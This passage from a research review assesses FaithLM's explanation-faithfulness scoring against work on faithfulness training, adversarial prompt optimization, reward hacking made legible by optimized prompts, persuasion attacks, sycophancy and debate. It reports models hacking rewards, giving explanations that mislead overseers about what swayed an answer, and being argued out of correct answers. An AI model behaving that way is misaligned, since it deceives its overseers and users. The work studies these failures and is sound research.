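But Ferreira and colleagues added the disclaimers both to responses that had already admitted using the cue and to those that had not, so the disclaimers didn't reward honesty directly. They removed some of the advantage of hiding the cue, but mainly discouraged the model from using it at all. With the larger reward model, the profession's effect on single pronoun answers fell from 17.6 to 9.8 percentage points, while acknowledgments rose from 25.8 to 31.2 percent. Acknowledgments in the algebra setting never exceeded about 5 percent,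 with or without disclaimers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a different outcome in code repair, where the model still cheated on its tests after training for faithfulness, but the cheating became more visible in its reasoning.

The final check was not fully independent, because it tested for the same changes in the answer that had triggered the disclaimers in training. The automatic system for detecting acknowledgments agreed with human labels 95 percent of the time for algebra but only 79 percent for pronouns. The method also works only if someone already suspects a particular cue and can remove it without changing much else, so an overseer looking for unknown reasons could not use it.

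### Rewarding accurate mentions

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded explanations for mentioning a cue when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. I is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is

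r = 1 if M = I, and r = 0 otherwise

Cheah and colleagues aimed to raise Phi-CCT, the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. Phi-CCT is a yes-or-no version of the correlation that Siegel and colleagues used to evaluate explanations in 2024. A correlation can't serve as the reward for a single explanation, so Cheah and colleagues rewarded agreement between I and M in each case.

Unlike PEX and the contradiction score, this reward depends on the influence of the inserted text rather than the influence of the explanation, so an explanation can't earn more by being persuasive.

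Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets, one about whether one sentence follows from another and one about social situations. They tested the models on other questions from these datasets and on two new datasets.

| Model and insertion | Original datasets, before | Original datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
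| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

These gains are large on the original datasets, but they transferred strongly to new ones only for Qwen with opinions. For random words, the correlations on new datasets stayed close to zero, and Qwen's hardly changed.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, which they attribute to training on random words and testing on opinions. However, their full results list 0.178 for training on opinions and testing on random words, and only 0.057 for the reverse. Both correlations are small, and Qwen showed nothing similar. The models seem to have learned to mention a particular kind of cue, with at most a weak general habit of reporting what influenced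 them.

A separate experiment suggests that detecting an influence and reporting it are different skills. Cheah and colleagues trained models on labelled examples to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. On the original datasets, Qwen's predictions for random words had a correlation of 0.552 with the actual changes. But when models trained this way were asked to explain their answers, their explanations did not mention the influences.

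Cheah and colleagues anticipated several ways of gaming the reward. A model could always mention the insertion or never mention it, so they balanced the data to make insertions change the answer half the time. Either strategy would then result in an average reward of 0.5 and a correlation of zero. A model could also write less to reduce the risk of mentioning something that had no influence, or copy large parts of the question to make sure it mentioned the insertion.

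Cheah and colleagues found no increase in copying, but the explanations became shorter, especially those that did not mention the insertion. A short explanation can be accurate, but they note that an overseer may lose useful context.

Their examples also contain a pattern that neither check would catch. One question describes an old man standing on a sidewalk and asks whether he is napping at a house. Qwen originally answered "No" but switched to "Maybe" when the prompt added that a friend had chosen that option. After training on opinions, it still explained that the description didn't give enough information, then added that the friend's answer of "C" was correct.

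This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word "friend". But it presents the friend's opinion as something the model agreed with after working out the answer, even though the opinion had changed the answer. An overseer would learn that the opinion was in the prompt, which is an improvement, but would still be misled about its role. Other examples do the same with a colleague's opinion. A few examples can't show how common this pattern is, but the reward gives the model no reason to avoid it. A stricter reward would require the explanation to say that the opinion affected the answer.

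Some of the labels may also have become wrong during training. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and kept using those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have drifted toward the old labels, which could account for part of the gain. They did not measure this drift or check whether the models still answered as accurately.

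### The four results

| Experiment | What the training rewarded | Evidence beyond the reward | Did faithfulness rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Daumé | Explanations that move the model toward its own answer | Students matched their teachers better by 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points | Probably somewhat, but explanations that only taught the task could also have helped |
| Mendi and Bent | Correct decisions, with a bonus if cutting the reasoning short would change them | Dependence on content, measured against filler, was 12.6 points before training and 6.3 to 11.0 after | No |
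| Ferreira and colleagues | Responses that a reward model scores highly, with or without a disclaimer about the cue | Removing the cue showed more unfaithful explanations in six of eight comparisons after training on text alone | It usually fell with text alone; disclaimers helped with pronouns but had little effect on algebra |
| Cheah and colleagues | Mentioning an insertion only if it changed the answer | Correlations on new datasets were 0.691 and 0.246 for opinions, and below 0.1 for random words | Yes for mentioning familiar kinds of cue, but a mention need not describe the cue's role correctly |

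## Comparison with adversarial prompt optimization

FaithLM belongs to a group of methods that search for text that changes a model's output, without changing the model's weights. *Prompt optimization* is a search for prompt text that makes a model produce a chosen output. People use it to improve a model's accuracy, to reproduce the effect of another prompt, or, in adversarial work, to make a model behave in ways its developers tried to prevent. Years of research on the results of these searches give some indication of what a search for influential explanations is likely to find.

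Prompt optimization and FaithLM's search for explanations are closely related mathematically. In its simplest form, prompt optimization looks for the text q that maximizes P(a | q), the probability of a chosen output a when q is in the prompt. FaithLM's score is f(X) − f(X | ¬E). The first term doesn't depend on the explanation, so the highest-scoring explanation is the one whose contrary statement, ¬E, makes the original answer least likely. If there are only two possible answers, as in COPA, this is the same as maximizing the probability of the other answer, so FaithLM's search is a form of prompt optimization restricted to text that contradicts an explanation.

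### Two ways to search

One family of methods needs access to the model's weights and searches over *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. The search uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each token would raise the probability of the chosen output. It then tests some promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The procedure does not favour text that people can read.

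In the other family, a language model writes the candidates. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, OPRO. A language model reads a list of earlier instructions with their scores, along with a few example problems, and writes new instructions meant to score higher. The system tests these and adds them to the list. In an example list from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), starting the answer with "The answer is" scored 51 on maths problems, while "Let's solve the problem" scored 72. The method doesn't need access to the weights of the model it is meant to influence.

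Later methods give the optimizer more information. In GEPA (2025), it also reads the target model's responses and the reward for each. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on at least one example, which makes the search less likely to settle early on a single idea. *p1* (2026) lists several other recent methods that use natural-language feedback to improve prompts.

Both of FaithLM's loops belong to this second family. The loop that improves the trigger prompt closely resembles OPRO but uses a different score. The loop that improves explanations applies the same idea to a single question.

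| | Search guided by gradients | Search by a language model | FaithLM's search for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimized | A string of tokens | An instruction, usually for a whole task | An explanation of one answer |
| What text is allowed | Any tokens, unless the search penalizes unnatural text | Whatever the language model writes, usually ordinary sentences | Sentences that give reasons for the answer |
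| What the target model reads | The optimized string | The optimized instruction | A contrary statement based on the explanation |
| What counts as success | A high probability of the chosen output | A high average score over many examples | A change from the original answer |
| What the searcher knows about the target model | Its weights and gradients | Scores of earlier instructions, and sometimes the model's responses | One answer, and the scores of earlier explanations |

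OPRO's instructions have to work on many questions. Yang and colleagues tested the best ones on questions the search had not used, which exposes instructions that scored well by accident. *p1* notes that optimized prompts may either capture reusable behaviour or overfit to narrow patterns. FaithLM's trigger prompts passed a test on new datasets, but an explanation of one answer can't be tested on other questions because it applies only to that answer.

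### Effective text that says something else

Even with ordinary instructions, it can be hard to predict from the meaning how well one will work. Yang and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L solved 71.8 percent of grade-school maths problems when given the instruction "Let's think step by step", but only 58.8 percent with a longer version that also asked it to be sure of having the right answer. The best instruction their search found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", reached 80.2 percent.

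*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu et al., 2021) found a much wider gap in *continuous prompts*. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. A continuous prompt consists of vectors that training adjusts directly, so they need not correspond to any words. One way to interpret such a prompt is to look up the word closest to each vector.

Khashabi and colleagues tested this interpretation by training prompts to perform a task while staying close to an unrelated text. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6 to 2.3 percent, depending on the task, compared with prompts trained without this restriction. The words closest to each trained prompt largely reproduced the chosen text. A prompt that made the model classify the sentiment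 of film reviews could therefore read as an instruction to reverse their sentiment.

The models were versions of GPT-2, which is now very old, although the effect was stronger in the larger ones. Khashabi and colleagues were deliberately looking for misleading prompts, and the model never received the misleading words, only vectors near them. Their result shows that this way of reading a continuous prompt is unreliable, but not how often a search over actual text would find something misleading.

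Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched over actual text. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, they collected 100 responses from Vicuna-7B and used gradients to find another prompt that made those responses likely. They measured how much the two prompts' effects differed using KL divergence, which is zero if both prompts give every response the same probability. For comparison, they had GPT-4 guess the original prompt from the responses.

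One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string of broken words, including "stars" and a misspelling of "effect", with a divergence of only 4.4. The search's results were closer to the original in effect 92 percent of the time when it started from GPT-4's guesses, but only 54 percent of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

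These "evil twins" also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave them to several models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. It gave the top rating to 75 percent of the responses from Gemini Pro, 62 percent of those from GPT-4 and 36 percent of those from Claude 3 Haiku. The strings therefore can't depend entirely on quirks of Vicuna.

### Newer models

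Models from 2026 still respond to text that seems irrelevant. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions that did not mention the task. For maths problems, for example, a filter rejected instructions containing words such as "calculate" or "number". Many of the instructions described rituals, sealed rooms or night watches. The search kept the highest-scoring instructions, and the language model varied them over three rounds.

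Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2 percent on seven benchmarks with the resulting instructions. It averaged 68.0 percent with prompts from PromptWizard, an optimizer that can describe the task, and at most 60.1 percent with standard prompts such as a request to think step by step. Three smaller models did slightly worse with the spurious instructions than with the best alternative.

The strange imagery may not be what helped, because the instructions also told the model to answer directly and in a set format. In another version, Batorski and colleagues replaced most of the text with gibberish, keeping just enough English to give these directions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2 percent with the gibberish and 54.4 percent with the readable instructions. In a separate test on murder mysteries, however, the smallest model scored near chance with the format direction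 alone and did considerably better with an added role and tone of voice.

The search could also produce more specific behaviour. On the science questions, the best spurious instructions made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent for a direct command to pick the first answer. But the model that wrote the instructions had been given the aim and examples of how to hint at it, such as "the initial path is the only path". A reader who knew what the prompt did could probably see why it worked. Gibberish produced option A only 56.7 percent of the time.

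The spurious instructions were much less effective when the aim was hard to suggest indirectly. They made the same model answer maths problems with a prime number 15.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for a direct command. Meaning therefore seems to matter more when the desired output is more specific. Batorski and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters, so their results don't show how strongly the best current models respond to such text.

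### Unreadable prompts are partly intelligible

An unreadable prompt may still work partly through its meaning. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They could shorten 73 percent of the prompts without changing the output, which suggests that many of the odd tokens were there only because the search required ten tokens. The last token was nearly always essential and often led naturally into the continuation. Some of the other tokens were fillers that could be swapped for unrelated ones, and some were keywords at least loosely related to the output.

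Rakotonirina and colleagues also marked the tokens that looked important. These had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the tokens they considered replaceable. People can therefore partly work out how such a prompt works. But the researchers could see the output when they made these judgments, which is easier than predicting the output from the prompt alone.

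*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) goes further and argues that models can understand strings that look like noise to people. In its experiments, models trained on garbled instructions performed as well as models trained on the ordinary versions. On this view, some evil twins express much the same meaning as the original prompts in a form people can't read.

### What readability adds

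Searches may find gibberish simply because they don't ask for anything else. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that maximizing P(a | q) leaves out how likely q is as language. Bayes' rule supplies the missing term:

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

The first factor on the right rewards prompts that produce the answer, and the second rewards prompts that resemble natural text. Nando Tezoh and colleagues sampled prompts according to this product, starting from a readable question written by a model that works backwards from the answer. They compared their prompts with those from three gradient-based searches on 371 questions. A language model judged theirs the most plausible question for the answer in 329 cases. Their prompts made the answer only slightly less likely than the original questions did, at least for the 1-billion-parameter model they tested.

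The second factor was not enough alone. A gradient-based search that included it still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, but came much closer to natural text when it started from a readable question. Melamed and colleagues had also tried penalizing unnatural text, which made their prompts more readable but worsened the match with the original in 70 percent of cases. The penalized prompts still beat GPT-4's guesses 81 percent of the time.

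These results favour FaithLM, whose explanations are nearly always readable. But a readable text isn't necessarily the right one. In the *BayesPrompt* experiments, one question was who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the answer was Roger Federer. The new method produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". This is readable, concerns the right subject and leads to the same answer, but it is a different question. Many questions have the answer "Roger Federer", and P(q) is higher for the natural ones but doesn't identify which one somebody asked. An explainer has the same difficulty when several sensible reasons would support the target model's answer.

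### Prompts that reveal a loophole

The best evidence that optimized text can be informative comes from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to write prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B in three settings with a known flaw:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the hinted answer.
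- **Delusional ideas.** The score rewarded the model for agreeing with users who trusted AI too much, but not with sceptical users.
- **Word chains.** The model had to link two words through common phrases and criticize its own solution. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a weakness could lower the score.

The optimized prompts usually described the loophole openly. One told the model to look for an answer in the question's metadata and use it. On the hinted questions, 603 of 632 prompts stated the relevant strategy. Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train models on the same scores. In all three settings, when a method led to frequent hacking, the optimized prompts stated the strategy more often than the trained models' chains of thought did.

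Biddulph and Carroll also tested whether the stated strategies had an effect by having a language model delete the instructions that encouraged hacking and keep the rest. In the word-chain setting, this lowered the hacking rate from 47 to 25 percent. This removal test is better evidence of the strategies' effect than the prompt's wording alone.

These results call for caution because the optimizer was told to look for reward hacks in most versions of the experiment. Without this instruction, GEPA found the loophole much less often in two of the settings. On word chains, only one run without the instruction led to frequent hacking. The strategy was explicit in that run's prompts 32 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for prompts from the other versions with similar hacking rates, but it was explicit in the chains of thought only 1 percent of the time. The study also used a single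 target model and simple hacks that need no written reasoning, the kind that chains of thought are least likely to reveal.

A few prompts worked indirectly. One told the model to use jargon such as "Neurological" and "Quantum", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In most of these cases, the deletion step had removed the main description of the hack but left text that hinted at it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would usually notice such instructions.

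Conversely, on the hinted questions, 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely caused hacking still contained an instruction to hack. In most of these cases, the hint was an earlier answer by the model, and the user told the model not to rely on it. The model often followed the user instead of the optimized prompt.

This study suggests that reading a prompt can often reveal what it makes a model do. Describing a strategy is often the simplest way to get a model to follow it, so a search over prompts in ordinary language tends to produce a description. FaithLM's contrary statements are often just as explicit about their effect, but they explain the changed answer rather than the original one.

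Biddulph and Carroll report a limitation from an earlier version of the word-chain task. The model rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt said, so the optimized prompts did not need to mention hiding weaknesses. An optimized prompt mainly describes what it adds to the model's usual behaviour, while an explanation has to describe the usual behaviour itself, including habits the model shows unprompted.

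### Where the comparison fails

The most alarming results about prompts don't apply directly to explanations. FaithLM instructs its explainer to give objective reasons, so the explainer is very unlikely to produce an evil twin or a story about a sealed room, although FaithLM has no separate filter against irrelevant text.

FaithLM also applies much less optimization pressure. The gradient-based search that Rakotonirina and colleagues used could test up to 12,800 candidates for each prompt, and the main search in *Spurious Prompts* was designed to generate about 96. FaithLM tries at most 20 explanations per question and stops at the first flip. A shorter search is less likely to find text with a rare and peculiar effect.

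The most important difference is that when FaithLM scores an explanation, the target model reads the contrary statement instead of the explanation itself. This rewriting is likely to remove any accidental effect of the explanation's exact wording, much like the paraphrasing that Melamed and colleagues suggest as a defence against harmful prompts. The contrary statement can still have accidental effects of its own, and rewriting doesn't help when the content itself is persuasive, as with the applicant's unstable income.

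## Comparison with research on persuading models

Other research measures how much readable, persuasive claims can change a model's answers. Much of it studies *persuasion attacks*, which are deliberate attempts to argue a model into a false or unwanted answer.

FaithLM has a different purpose, but a contrary statement works like the simplest kind of persuasion attack because it is a readable claim that counts against the model's answer. The main difference is that an attack argues for a particular wrong answer, while a contrary statement denies a reason and may not mention any answer. Attack success rates therefore probably overstate how much a carefully written contrary statement would influence the model. They apply most directly to statements that reveal another answer, like the one about electricity and shocks.

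### Talking models out of correct answers

In an early experiment described in *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to talk five models out of facts they had stated correctly. For example, if a model answered that Jonah was the person swallowed by a whale in the Bible, the first message simply said that it was Noah. Up to three more messages then repeated this claim or argued for it by appealing to logic, the speaker's credentials or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again outside the recorded conversation, because a model's reply to an argument did not reliably show which answer it would give.

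The opening statement alone changed between 4.1 and 63.4 percent of correct answers, and four messages changed between 20.7 and 78.2 percent. GPT-4 was the most resistant. For a version of Vicuna-7B, one of FaithLM's target models, 63.7 percent of correct answers changed. Logical appeals worked best in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, although their arguments were made up. For example, one message claimed that the only whale large enough to swallow a man had died out before Jonah's time.

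The smallest effects may be partly due to chance. Xu and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, but when it answered them again before any persuasion, with slightly more randomness, it got only 95.4 percent right. Each conversation also ended as soon as the answer changed, so the totals include any change within four attempts, much as FaithLM's search counts any flip within 20.

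*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) used a setup closer to FaithLM's search. The target, DeepSeek-Chat, had no memory of earlier attempts, but in some versions the model writing the arguments could learn from its failures. A version that chose its approach at random and kept no memory obtained the false answer for 48 of 50 facts within eight attempts. Four versions with more elaborate methods obtained it for 45 to 47. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the results suggest that repeated attempts can be enough without learning.

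Cai also had a model classify whether DeepSeek-Chat stated the false answer as fact or merely followed the text, for instance by attributing the answer to it. DeepSeek-Chat merely followed the text in 15 to 21 percent of the successes. These shares are rough because the same model wrote, received and judged the arguments. They still suggest that a contrary statement may also earn a high score because the model simply reports what the prompt implies.

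### Newer models

Recent models differ widely in how easily an argument changes their answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions. A model that had answered correctly then read one of these arguments in a new session, introduced only as reasoning for another choice, and answered again. On average across argument lengths, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5 percent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3 percent.

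They then pooled the ten-sentence arguments from all seven models and chose, for each question, the one that had changed the most models' answers.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned after its own argument | After the most effective argument in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 69.4% |
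| GPT-5.1 | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.7% | 28.1% |

This selects for P, the persuasive part of the score, with R almost absent, because the arguments supported answers the models had rejected. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested the chosen arguments on the same models they had used to choose them, which somewhat inflates the gains. FaithLM's search likewise reports the score it used to select the explanation.

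The models that were hardest to persuade also tended to write the most persuasive arguments. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4 percent of the selected arguments and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.7 percent. FaithLM's main experiments paired large commercial explainers with small target models, the pairing where we would expect persuasion to be easiest.

These rates include any answers that would have changed without an argument. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, corrected for such changes by replaying each conversation with the user's objection deleted. They asked eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether the action in a short scenario was morally wrong. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection. The increase was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.9 points for the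 older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 showed no increase, even on scenarios where its own verdicts varied.

Models' resistance to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to their resistance to another, with a correlation of about zero between the two rankings. When the user mildly disputed a model's verdict without giving the opposite one, GPT-5 mini moved only 4.7 points, while Sonnet 4.6 moved 15.2. To find out how much of a contradiction score is mere susceptibility, researchers would therefore have to measure susceptibility with sentences much like FaithLM's own.

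Huang and Zhang also asked each model for its verdict 21 times beforehand. The opposing opinion's effect was about 40 points larger when at least four of these verdicts disagreed with the rest than when all 21 agreed. An explanation of an unstable answer could therefore get a higher contradiction score than an equally good explanation of a stable one. This makes it risky to compare FaithLM's scores across questions without checking how stable the original answers were.

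Larger or newer models do not always resist persuasion better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. Among the Qwen3.5 models in the table, the larger ones resisted better. But Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found the reverse for an earlier generation. After up to four misleading messages, Qwen 2.5-7B kept 49.3 percent of its answers on average, and the 72-billion-parameter version kept only 32.5 percent. Newer commercial models also vary. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 correct answers to 49 after the message "You are wrong!", while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 169 to 166.

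A better predictor may be whether the model can check a particular answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models that had solved a hard puzzle correctly gave in to pushback in 3.0 percent of conversations if they could usually solve it, but in 38.6 percent if they usually could not. The second figure comes from only 70 conversations, but the gap is large. Experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar pattern across subjects, with an average flip rate of 20.9 percent for elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent for moral disputes.

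Models are easily persuaded to change their answers in some subjects, including medicine. The six models that Huang and colleagues tested kept only 18.0 percent of their answers on medical questions, compared with 43.5 percent on general knowledge. FaithLM's very high score on medical exam questions may therefore be partly due to the subject.

### Which appeals work

No single appeal works best on every model. According to *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), claims of authority could persuade GPT-4o on facts about real people, where a large number of plausible arguments failed, but the arguments worked better on general knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that attributing a false claim to an authority made Mistral 7B more resistant to it.

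Evidence is mixed on how much the quality of reasoning matters to persuasion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models gave way more often when a rebuttal contained more detailed reasoning, even if it was flawed, but that a casual, assertive tone could matter more than reasoning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) attributes much of the persuasive advantage of reasoning models to features such as length and repetition. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that length had little overall effect, with one-sentence arguments changing 48.4 percent of answers on average and ten-sentence arguments 50.2 percent. That result matters most for FaithLM because its contrary statements are short and contain no rhetoric, which they don't seem to need.

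Some effective appeals contain no evidence. In a conversation in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepted it after the user presented the disagreement as a matter of personal trust. The appeal changed the model's answer without explaining why the model had originally thought the Earth was round.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

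FaithLM's explainer has to explain the target model's answer even when it is wrong. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, studied what models write when asked to defend a wrong answer to a question. Some of their questions came from ECQA, which FaithLM also used. One of these was what the government sometimes has too much of. The correct option is "control", but ChatGPT had to defend "trouble", and wrote that governments have too much trouble dealing with conflicts and challenges.

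Human readers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The ratings were also noisy. The three starting averages should have been about equal, because readers had not yet seen any explanation, but they differed by up to 0.78 points, more than the largest increase of 0.57.

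Model readers also varied in how they responded to explanations. On the ECQA questions, GPT-4's explanations raised Vicuna-33B's average rating from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM-70B's from 3.35 to 3.70, but left Mixtral's essentially unchanged. The models' ratings did not correlate significantly with human ratings. Using one model's reaction to estimate how convincing an explanation is to people, or to another model, is therefore likely to produce large errors.

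Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasive strategies in the explanations. On the ECQA questions, 79 to 90 percent of the explanations stressed advantages of the wrong answer over the alternatives, and 67 to 79 percent presented evidence selectively. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 92 to 95 percent reframed the question. For example, GPT-4 defended a wrong answer of "neutral" by arguing that the second sentence was accurate but not a complete summary of the first. At most 5 percent of the explanations appealed to authority.

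The prompt had told the models to convince an audience and not to admit that other options were possible, which probably encouraged these strategies, whereas FaithLM asks for objective reasons. Ajwani and colleagues did not examine explanations of correct answers or test which strategies changed readers' ratings, so the frequencies don't show that any strategy is a sign of error. Their work is relevant to FaithLM because it shows that a model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer from the question and the answer alone. The case might even be faithful if the target model made the same mistake, but the explainer had no evidence that it did.

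Persuasive wording can also mislead a model that grades text. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that all 14 models it tested as judges tended to give incorrect maths solutions higher scores when the solutions contained persuasive language. The increase was at most 4.2 percent for GPT-4o, the most resistant model.

### What a search for influence can reveal

The best argument for searches like FaithLM's is that they can discover something true and important about a model, even if it is not the reason for a particular answer. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) had vision-language models choose between photographs of two products, houses, job candidates or hotels, and searched for edits that made the models more likely to choose a given photograph. An image editor changed features such as the lighting and background, under instructions to keep the main subject the same, and the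 search kept the edits that a judge model preferred.

A single edit meant to make an image more appealing raised its chance of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Two of the three search methods usually added another 10 to 30 points. These gains appeared across nine models, although only one model had judged the edits during the search.

The three methods also produced similar edits, such as showing houses at twilight with lush gardens and job candidates in formal business clothes. Cherep and colleagues then wrote these themes into direct editing instructions and applied them without a search. The resulting images did slightly better than those from the search for job candidates, and nearly as well for hotels and houses. For products, they did worse than images from the simple request for a more appealing image. The results were similar on photographs the search had not used.

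This is good evidence of a *disposition*, a stable tendency to respond to certain features. An employer who learns that a model favours candidates in formal clothes has found a problem, whether or not clothes determined any past choice. But not every disposition found this way is a fault, since people showed some of the same preferences and some edits added amenities a sensible buyer might value.

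Suppose an employer's model chose one of two candidates who were both wearing T-shirts. A search might find that putting the rejected candidate in a suit would reverse the choice. The employer would learn that the model responds to suits, but clothes could not explain the original choice because both candidates wore T-shirts.

FaithLM's results, combined over many questions, could support conclusions about a model's dispositions. If statements about unstable income reversed approvals across thousands of loan applications, the bank would know that an unverified sentence about income can sway its model, and could use that to protect the model from manipulation. But Chuang and colleagues claim that an explanation is faithful to one answer, and a disposition to follow such sentences doesn't support that claim.

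### Debate between persuasive models

A defender could also object that persuasion doesn't necessarily threaten the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. In a debate, two models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

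| What the judge received | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| A debate between two models | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguers more persuasive, mostly by sampling several arguments and keeping the one a separate model rated most likely to win the judge's approval. This is much like FaithLM's selection by score, and it used no information about which answer was correct. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent.

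The same kind of optimization therefore had opposite effects because the setups differed. In a debate, an opponent had an incentive to expose false claims. One debater also had a correct answer to defend, and the story contained evidence for it. A tool marked whether each quotation appeared in the story, so neither side could invent a passage without the judge noticing. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right.

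FaithLM's explainer resembles the consultant because nobody argues against the contrary statement and the target model has no source to check it against. *Challenging the Evaluator* suggests that hearing only one side matters, since models accepted a rebuttal more often in conversation than when they judged both positions together. One-sided persuasion may not favour the truth much with people either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive with true and false claims when their listeners were unsure. False claims were less persuasive only with listeners who were already confident of the truth.

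Adding an opponent to FaithLM would not be enough, because debate tests whether a claim is true, while FaithLM is meant to test whether the model relied on it. A debate about whether magnets attract steel would favour the claim that they do, whether or not the target model used that fact to choose the paperclip. If true claims are easier to defend, the contradiction score could even become less accurate, because a model that resists false contrary statements will give a low score to a correct explanation that cites a true fact. A useful debate would have to be about the model's reasons, with evidence about how the model works in place of the story.

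### Moving the model from either answer

The *both-sides check* directly tests whether a search measures susceptibility. Suppose the invented bank's model approves some applications and refuses others. The bank runs the search on both groups, looking for explanations whose contradictions reverse the model's decision. If the search succeeds with 90 percent of the approvals and 88 percent of the refusals, its success hardly depends on which decision the model made. The score then mainly measures how easily the model's decisions can be changed.

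The defender can reasonably reply that the model may have had real reasons for both its approvals and its refusals, and that the search may have found them all. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this objection. The experimenter inserts an answer the model never chose into the conversation, as if the model had given it, and the explainer supplies reasons for it. The model had no reasons for that answer, so contradicting the supplied ones should have little effect on it. If contradicting them works as well as it does for answers the model did choose, a changed answer can't be evidence that the model had the stated reason.

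The check needs a control without the contrary statement, because a model may return to its usual answer anyway. When Huang and Zhang replaced a model's usual verdict with one it gave only occasionally, nine of ten models moved back toward the usual verdict under pressure, almost regardless of the content of the user's message. The check is therefore most informative on questions where the model is about equally likely to give either answer.

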